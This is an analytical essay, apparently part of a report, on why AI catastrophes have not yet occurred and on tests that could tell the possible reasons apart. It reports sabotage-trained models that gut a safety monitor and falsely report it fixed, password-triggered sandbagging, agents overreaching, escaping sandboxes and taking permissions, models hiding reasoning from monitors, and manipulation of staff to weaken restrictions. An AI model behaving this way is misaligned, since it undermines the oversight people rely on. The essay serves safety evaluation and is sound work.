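In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, the software engineer Martyn Thomas (2017) defends the preparations, some of which he led for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche. He argues that other people's work rescued the late starters. Suppliers had already corrected many products, and automatic tools had cut the cost of repairing a line of code from a dollar or two to a few cents. He also quotes estimates of spending in 1999 of about $195 per telephone line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. On those figures, Italy did less than the United States but still a substantial amount. The Senate committee also reports that many organisations abroad simply turned their computers' clocks back.

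Quiggin had already answered part of this. He argues that if engineers really had to check huge numbers of individual devices, Italy could not have relied much on work done elsewhere, and that if starting late was so cheap, Australia should have done the same.

The two sides disagree about how likely Italy was to have few problems if preparation mattered. Say the probability was 10% if preparation mattered and 90% if people had exaggerated the threat. Italy's having few problems would then favour exaggeration by 9 to 1. But if cheap late repairs raised the 10% to 70%, it would favour exaggeration by only 1.3 to 1.

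Tests on individual systems gave clearer answers. In 1998, according to Thomas, a Swedish nuclear operator set the clocks in a reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. When Chrysler did the same at a car plant, the security system wouldn't let anyone in or out. These systems needed repair, although the reactor failed safely. By contrast, tests of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, suggested that few needed repair. These tests lowered the expected failure rate from 2–3% to 0.001% in late 1999, according to the Senate committee.

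Preparation therefore seems to explain the lack of trouble in some systems but not in others. The reasons may also differ between countries. *A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments* compares the United States with Russia, supposedly one of the least prepared countries, and finds the same outcome in both, "although for different reasons".

Nobody knows how many Y2K failures there were. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many there. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes its chairman, Senator Bob Bennett, as saying that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk about their problems. In Britain, a hospital computer system miscalculated women's ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome. The error came to light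 only after a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected babies.

### What each explanation predicts

Setting a reactor's clock forward changes only one thing, whereas Italy and the United States differ in many ways at once. The table lists tests of language models that likewise change one thing at a time. Each column gives the result to expect if that explanation is the main reason a particular pathway has not led to a catastrophe. A sealed simulation is a simulated world with no connection to real systems.

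| Observation | Capability | Disposition | Safeguards | Autonomy | Detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one factor at a time in a sealed simulation | Supplying the missing skill raises simulated harm most | Training away the model's reluctance raises it most | Switching off safeguards raises it most | Giving wider access raises it most | Serious harm occurs with nothing removed |
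| Remove two factors at once | Harm is high in every pair that includes skill | Harm is high in every pair that includes reluctance | Harm is high in every pair that includes safeguards | Harm is high in every pair that includes access | Serious harm occurs with nothing removed |
| Train a copy to attempt harm, and give it wide access and no safeguards | The copy fails | The copy succeeds, but the original rarely tries | The copy succeeds until testers restore the safeguards | The copy succeeds until testers restore the usual limits on access | The copy succeeds |
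| Have blind auditors examine the real model and others with planted flaws | No clear prediction | They find the planted flaws, and nothing as serious in the real model | They find the real model willing to do or assist harm | No clear prediction | They miss many planted flaws |
| Audit random samples of past logs | Serious attempts that failed for lack of skill | Refusals of serious requests, and hardly any attempts by agents | Competent attempts that a safeguard stopped | Few sessions with access to anything dangerous | Serious failures that nobody reported |
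| Widen autonomy in stages with the model held fixed | Attempts may increase, but they fail | Hardly any attempts at any stage | Blocked attempts increase | Harm increases | Careful reviews find much more harm than staff report |

Testers can remove lack of skill as a factor by having a human expert supply the steps that the model gets wrong. AISI has tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 in a related setting, a simulation in which the model does safety research inside an AI company. Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is a rougher version of the experiment, because several safeguards are missing at once and the users also differ.

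Removing two factors at once exposes redundant barriers. Suppose a willing model makes a competent attempt in one run in 10,000, and safeguards miss one competent attempt in 10,000. Removing only the model's incompetence or only the safeguards still leaves about a 90% chance that 1,000 runs all end harmlessly, while removing both makes every run end in a simulated catastrophe. With four factors, a full experiment needs eleven conditions: one with nothing removed, four with one factor removed, and six with two removed.

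**Training a copy to attempt harm** separates ability from willingness, because a copy that has learned to try no longer has the original's reason for holding back. Clymer and colleagues describe a less dangerous version, in which testers choose smaller tasks that anyone causing the catastrophe would have to be able to do, train the model on human demonstrations of those tasks, and see whether it still fails. They consider failure strong evidence of inability, at least for the strategies in the demonstrations.

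The demonstrations have to match the task closely. In the sandbagging experiments by Taylor and colleagues, models that held back on some tasks did not regain their performance on them after training on tasks where they had not held back, or after training to stop refusing.

Auditing logs comes closest to separating all five explanations, since each predicts different contents. The sample of sessions has to be random because a search of flagged sessions would find only the kinds of failure that the flagging system can detect. It also has to be very large. If one session in a million contains a serious attempt, investigators would need to sample about three million sessions for a 95% chance of including such an attempt. They could reduce this number by sampling more heavily from sessions in which an agent had dangerous access.

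OpenAI points out that blocking an action limits what the company can learn about how the model would have behaved otherwise. Investigators could recover some of this information by continuing the blocked sessions as though nothing had stopped them, in the kind of simulation that OpenAI used for its employees' coding tasks. The number of continued attempts that succeed would estimate how many competent attempts the safeguards had stopped, a figure no developer has published. However, a model might recognise the simulation and behave differently.

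Companies often give agents more freedom when a better model arrives, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a new problem. To separate the two, a company could keep the model the same, give wider permissions to a randomly chosen half of its teams, and compare the two halves before going further. It would have to do this with work that can't kill anyone, so the experiment would measure precursors to catastrophes rather than catastrophes themselves.

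### Blind audits of deliberately flawed models

Of these tests, blind auditing has the most published results. One group trains flaws into models, and auditors who don't know how the models were trained try to find the flaws. Their success depends heavily on how well the models conceal them.

In an experiment at Anthropic, the auditor did very well with models that made little effort to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work. When a simulated employee asked one version to repair a crashing safety monitor, it emptied the monitor's lists of suspicious phrases and said the problem was fixed.

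A researcher had two hours to tell these three models from two harmless ones, using about 2,100 test conversations that an automated auditor had produced. He sorted all five correctly, which tossing a coin for each model would achieve one time in 32. The auditor's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had found clear evidence against the other two, but that evidence got lost among thousands of other conversations.

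The auditors did much worse in the game run by Taylor and colleagues, where the opposing team tried to fool them. That team had trained two of five models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and it could use the password to prove that the models still had the ability. It had also given the honest models odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious.

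After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two underperformers and wrongly flagged all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two of the five right, slightly below the 2.5 that random guessing would average.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger set of 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and was also trained not to confess it. An automated auditor questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. With the best tool, which used another model to write varied passages for the audited model to continue, the success rate was 58.0%.

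That tool worked in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models that had learned from examples, and most of that benefit disappeared when the models were trained more strongly not to confess.

These rates suggest how strong the evidence from a clean audit is. If an audit finds a serious flaw 58% of the time when there is one, and never raises a false alarm, a clean result is about 2.4 times (1/0.42) as likely for a sound model as for a flawed one. The ratio would be about 1.6 if the audit found 35.5% of flaws, and 100 if it found 99%. Developers' audits use more people and better tools than this automated auditor, so their clean results are probably stronger evidence, but only tests with planted flaws can show how much stronger.

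A planted flaw may also be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident. Taylor and colleagues note that their models had learned to underperform directly, so the models didn't have to reason about it in writing, where an auditor could have read it. A model that worked out its own reasons for underperforming might be easier to catch, or it might adapt to the auditors' methods.

### Overreach and willingness to cause a catastrophe

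AISI's July tests, in which agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, show how the same data can be strong evidence on one question and almost none on another. Suppose the first question is whether agents overreach in 1% or 8% of runs under those conditions. The likelihood ratio is

(0.08 / 0.01)^10 × (0.92 / 0.99)^112 ≈ 290,000

Each of the ten runs with an unsanctioned action is 8 times as likely under the higher rate, and each of the other 112 is slightly more likely under the lower one. Someone who had thought the lower rate a thousand times as likely as the higher should now think the higher rate about 290 times as likely as the lower.

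The comparison unfairly favors 8% because that figure is close to the observed rate, but the data would still favor 4% over 1% by about 33,000 to 1. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the runs as independent, when they were all attempts at the same two challenges. If the 122 runs were so alike that they carried only a fifth as much information as independent runs, the ratio for 8% against 1% would fall to about 12 to 1. The higher rate would still be better supported for agents with internet access, no developers' filters and instructions to attack something.

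The second question is whether such agents would be willing to cause a catastrophe. A ruthless agent would do anything to finish its task, while a restrained one would cut corners but stop if people could die. Both might sneak code into an open-source project, as one agent tried to do, because that puts nobody in obvious danger. If the ruthless agent overreaches in 10% of runs and the restrained one in 8%, then observing 10 cases in 122 runs is hardly any evidence, since it favours the restrained agent by only about 1.3 to 1.

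Google DeepMind's results for its own models leave the same question open. *Gram* (2026) reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated runs across 17 scenarios that gave them a reason to commit sabotage. In many of these cases, the models misbehaved because they were overeager, either pursuing the goal too hard or getting carried away with a role.

A better test would keep the task the same and increase the harm the shortcut causes, as Anthropic did to some extent when it edited the Mythos 5 transcript. In one version the shortcut might crash a test server, and in another it might cut the power to a hospital. The ruthless agent would take the shortcut about equally often in both, while the restrained agent would not take it in the second. The test would need a convincing simulation and many runs. Even if no agent cut the power in 122 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence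 limit on the true rate would still be 2.4%.

### Data that cannot separate them

Some of the figures that people most often cite do little or nothing to separate the explanations:

- More quiet months. Another six months without a catastrophe would favour a rate of 0.01 a year over 0.1 by only 1.05 to 1, and wouldn't show which factor was keeping the rate low.
- User counts. They don't show how many people or agents had a chance to cause a catastrophe.
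- Good audit scores from models that recognise tests. OpenAI warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the same score can become weaker evidence over time.
- Totals of blocked requests. The number goes up if more people want to do harm, but also if the developer makes the filter stricter.
- Failure at a task that the model may not have tried to do. The failure favours the capability explanation only if it persists after testers have trained the model on correct examples of the same task.

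## Which explanations lapse as capabilities grow

An explanation that is correct for past models lapses for later ones if the factor it relies on no longer keeps a catastrophe unlikely. Growing capabilities affect each of the five factors differently.

### What greater ability does to each explanation

The capability explanation lapses by definition once models can do what a catastrophe requires, and the date differs by pathway. Around April 2026, lack of skill stopped being a good reason to expect agents to fail against weakly defended networks. Limits on what models can do may still prevent an expert from making a novel biological weapon with their help.

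Safeguards hold only against users and models that can't get past them. Clymer and colleagues use the structure of an inability argument to assess whether anyone can evade the safeguards. The safeguards explanation therefore depends partly on limited capability, and it lapses when models or their users become good enough at evasion.

The autonomy explanation lapses mostly because people choose to give agents more autonomy. An agent doesn't gain more permissions by becoming more skilled, unless it takes them for itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. But a more skilled agent is more useful, so people give it more to do. They could reverse that choice, although this gets harder once a business depends on its agents.

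The detection explanation could get stronger as models become more capable, because they may also get better at hiding what they do. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports claims that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for their monitors. The sources are anonymous and published no measurements, but their claims fit AISI's finding that models are becoming harder to monitor.

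Investigators are also finding more incidents. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some delays in disclosure may have little to do with a model hiding its actions. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

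The disposition explanation is the only one that doesn't necessarily lapse as capabilities grow. A model that is unwilling to hurt people doesn't become willing just because it gets better at chemistry. But developers may have tested its good conduct only in situations where misconduct could not have benefited the model.

In the earlier example of a system that behaves well because it might get caught, misconduct was worth the risk only if the chance of getting caught was below 10%. If better concealment cut that chance from 50% to 5%, the system would start to misbehave even though its preferences had not changed.

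A sincere disposition can also fail in situations that testers never reached. Clymer and colleagues give the example of users who collectively put more effort into getting around a model's refusals than its testers did. They also warn of "black swans", rare inputs that make a model misbehave catastrophically. Suppose one conversation in ten million triggers such a failure. Testers who try a million conversations would have a 90% chance of seeing none, but a billion conversations in ordinary use would produce about 100 failures.

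### Which safety arguments suit which stage

Developers who write safety cases have to plan for these lapses. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to rely on inability because developers already test for dangerous capabilities and arguably already make inability arguments in their system cards. The alternatives lack well-established methods, and nobody had tried them in the real world when the paper appeared in 2024. Developers will need these alternatives once models are more dangerous, so they will be relying on the least-tested arguments when mistakes would do the most harm.

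Best practice in other industries is to start building the safety case while designing the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 critique, observes that safety cases for AI alignment depart from established practice and that their arguments have been used to justify systems that were already developed. A developer who starts that late may find that the inability argument has lapsed and that nothing is ready to replace it.

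Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, work through the sequence for one threat, a misaligned model inside an AI company that deceives, bribes or blackmails employees into weakening its restrictions. They thought that models in 2025 were unlikely to manage an advanced attack of this kind, so developers could still argue that their models were incapable of it. For example, they suggest it would be enough to show with 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. Even if the model never succeeded, that would take about 4,600 independent attempts per task, since 0.999^4600 is about 1%. Realistic tests of manipulation also need human participants, so even showing inability would be expensive.

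In the control argument, a red team trains a substitute model to manipulate people or models standing in for employees, and measures how often the company's protections stop it. The result puts an upper limit on the risk only if the substitute is at least as manipulative as the real model. Dassanayake and colleagues expect that assumption to become hard to justify once models are comparable to human experts.

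The arguments from inability and control hold only while a model's capabilities stay below some level, so the paper predicts that both will eventually fail, leaving only trustworthiness. But it considers the current evidence for trustworthiness insufficient. A model may behave well in a simulated temptation because it recognises the test, and if training logs show less manipulation over time, the model may have learned to hide it.

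In 2024, Clymer and colleagues rated 16 safety arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. One of the highest-ranked arguments relies on models having to reason in text that people can read. AISI's findings from December 2026 suggest that this argument is weakening.

In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that trained good conduct will not keep agents safe once other explanations lapse. A chatbot's harm is in its text, they say, so developers can train it to refuse. But whether an agent's action is harmful depends on what its user has authorised, so deleting a file might be fine in one job and disastrous in another. They conclude that developers can't train this kind of safety into a model's weights and should instead give each agent only the permissions it needs, enforced from outside the model.

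An agent can't use a connection that doesn't exist, however capable it is, which gives narrow permissions one advantage over a filter. But if a model can persuade the person who can grant the connection, outside limits also work only while its capabilities stay below some level, as in the argument about manipulation. Li and Zhao give a good reason to keep permissions narrow for as long as possible, but their proposal doesn't remove the need for a trustworthy model in the long run.

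### Why the lapses may coincide

One gain in ability can weaken several barriers. Suppose a new model is much better at finding flaws in software. Its attacks are more likely to be competent (k), it is more likely to find a hole in its sandbox (f), and companies give it more access because it is also a better programmer (n). If these three factors each double and the chance of an attempt (d) stays the same, the rate of catastrophes rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2).

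The next table repeats the doubling in the four imaginary worlds from the product model. No probability can exceed 1, so k can't double in the disposition and autonomy worlds, where every attempt is already competent.

| World | Original rate per year | After one doubling | After two | After three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 5.12 |
| Disposition | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
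| Safeguards | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 5.12 |
| Autonomy | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |

The rate rises 64-fold even in the disposition world, where models stay equally reluctant throughout, because there are more occasions for a rare bad attempt and safeguards stop fewer of these attempts. The same level of reluctance can therefore become insufficient as capabilities grow.

If limited capability explains why no catastrophe has happened yet, the first doubling would barely show in the record, because the probability of a quiet year would fall only from 99% to 92%. After the third doubling, it would be about 0.6%.

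Nobody has shown that real gains in ability double all three factors together, and some gains may lower d, because a model that understands its instructions better should overstep them less often by mistake. The calculation still shows why it is risky to treat the barriers as separate and expect one to hold until another is ready.

### How a quiet record widens autonomy

An operator whose agent has worked for a year without trouble has a sensible reason to trust it with more, but extending trust faster than the record justifies is dangerous. Anthropic's data on Claude Code are consistent with trust growing with experience, since experienced users let the agent run without manual approval more often than new users do.

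In the autonomy world, models start with one opening a year, and each opening has a 1% chance of ending in a catastrophe. Suppose operators double the number of openings after every year without a catastrophe. After six years there have been 63 openings, and the probability that none ended in a catastrophe is 0.99^63, or 53%. In the seventh year there are 64 more, with a 47% chance of at least one catastrophe, even though neither the model nor its safeguards have changed. To rule out a 1% risk per opening with 95% confidence, operators would have needed about 300 openings without a catastrophe before they expanded.

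A model's past opportunities to cause harm must also resemble the new ones if its record is to be strong evidence of how it will behave. An agent's record from a year of answering a water company's letters is weak evidence of how it would run the pumps.

Some safety standards are so strict that no record of years without a catastrophe could show that a system meets them. In an illustrative safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. If the risk stayed constant, ruling out that level with 95% confidence would take about 30 million years without such an event.

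A misaligned model could exploit this same tendency to trust a good record. Dassanayake and colleagues imagine one that does useful safety research, asks for wider access to speed it up, and answers doubts by citing its track record. Their example is hypothetical, but people would tend to trust such a record even if the model were not misaligned.

Known failures tend to slow the expansion of autonomy. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training its most advanced models in October. The precursors of 2026 have therefore reduced autonomy in at least one important place. Undetected precursors can't have this effect, so autonomy would also tend to expand faster if models got better at concealing them.

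### The case that safeguards keep pace

Safeguards can improve as models do. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, so it isn't fixed. He also argues that capable AI systems are likely to be among the best defenses against careless or malicious ones.

In the product model, safeguards would have to improve quickly to keep the rate constant. If openings and competence both double, f must fall to a quarter of its old value. If f only halves, the rate doubles, which is still much better than an eightfold increase.

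OpenAI made such an improvement during its 11-day pause in training, when it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

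Defenders have advantages over attackers. They can inspect their own code and logs, repeat a failed attack without getting caught, and use a new model before the public has it. If open-weight models stay several months behind the best closed models, defenders also have that long to fix vulnerabilities before criminals can run an equally capable model without the developer's safeguards.

But a repair helps only after people install it, and an attacker needs only one system that nobody has updated. In the same exercise, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version at the time.

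The repairs may also be incomplete. When METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring, they found weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from it. The two organisations had not verified OpenAI's fixes, according to The Straits Times.

As models improve, the agents that already lead part of Anthropic's research could also look for better ways to align and examine models, though it is less clear how much this will help. An agent that escapes from a sandbox has clearly found a hole in it, but a model that behaves well in tests after a new kind of training may have learned only to pass them. Automated research may therefore help containment more than alignment, at least at first.

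Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution would be enough for a superintelligence. Insiders disagree about this. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", while some of her other sources thought the control problem was fixable. OpenAI's repairs are good evidence that defenders can benefit from better models now, but weak evidence about models that understand the defences better than the defenders do.

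### Pauses and withheld models

Developers can also wait for their safeguards to catch up. Several did so in 2026:

- Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after its July disclosures, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).
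- OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its researchers raised safety concerns. It released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.
- In November, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay.
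- Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

These decisions are evidence against the forecast that developers will release every model as soon as it works. During a pause, a company can strengthen its safeguards without also having to handle a more capable model. Alignment and security research is exempt from the 14-day wait, so it gets a short head start.

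However, the delays are small compared with the pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, a year in which all progress stopped for six weeks would still bring as much improvement as about 92 weeks at the old speed.

Outsiders also can do little to check a pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The post still accepts that the schedule probably changed, because Anthropic had described a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. It adds that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before it announced the delay.

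Competition limits how long a company will pause on its own. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training models that cross specific danger thresholds. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's argument that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. Amodei now wants the law to block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law would also bind rivals, but as of December 2026 it is only a proposal.

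Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it but protects much less against misalignment, since the company's own agents can still cause harm. For example, an unreleased model took part in the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding models also means that the public record increasingly describes models weaker than the ones that matter most.

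### Signs that an explanation is ending

Each of the first four explanations in the table lapses when its factor stops preventing a catastrophe. The detection explanation lapses when investigators can find the failures that were missing from the record.

| Explanation | What ends it | A sign that it is ending | State in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Models gain the last missing skill on a pathway | Models trained to attempt the whole task begin to succeed in realistic simulations | Over for breaking into networks that nobody is watching, open for turning a break-in into a catastrophe and for novices making known biological weapons |
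| Disposition | Models meet situations unlike their training, or chances to gain from serious harm | Misconduct persists as the harm becomes clearer and more severe | Doubtful for agents that overreach to finish a task, stronger for openly destructive requests |
| Safeguards | Users or agents learn to evade them faster than developers repair them | Planted attacks succeed more often, and outsiders find breaches before developers do | Stronger at OpenAI since July but not fully verified, and mostly absent from open-weight models |
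| Autonomy | Operators give agents lasting control of dangerous systems, or agents take it | Companies remove approval steps from work in which a mistake could kill many people | Probably holding in hospitals and factories, much weaker inside AI companies |
| Detection | Monitoring and disclosure become good enough to reveal nearly all serious failures | Monitors catch nearly all well-hidden planted failures, and random audits of old logs find little that is new | Still plausible for precursors, because reviews keep finding old cases while models become harder to monitor |
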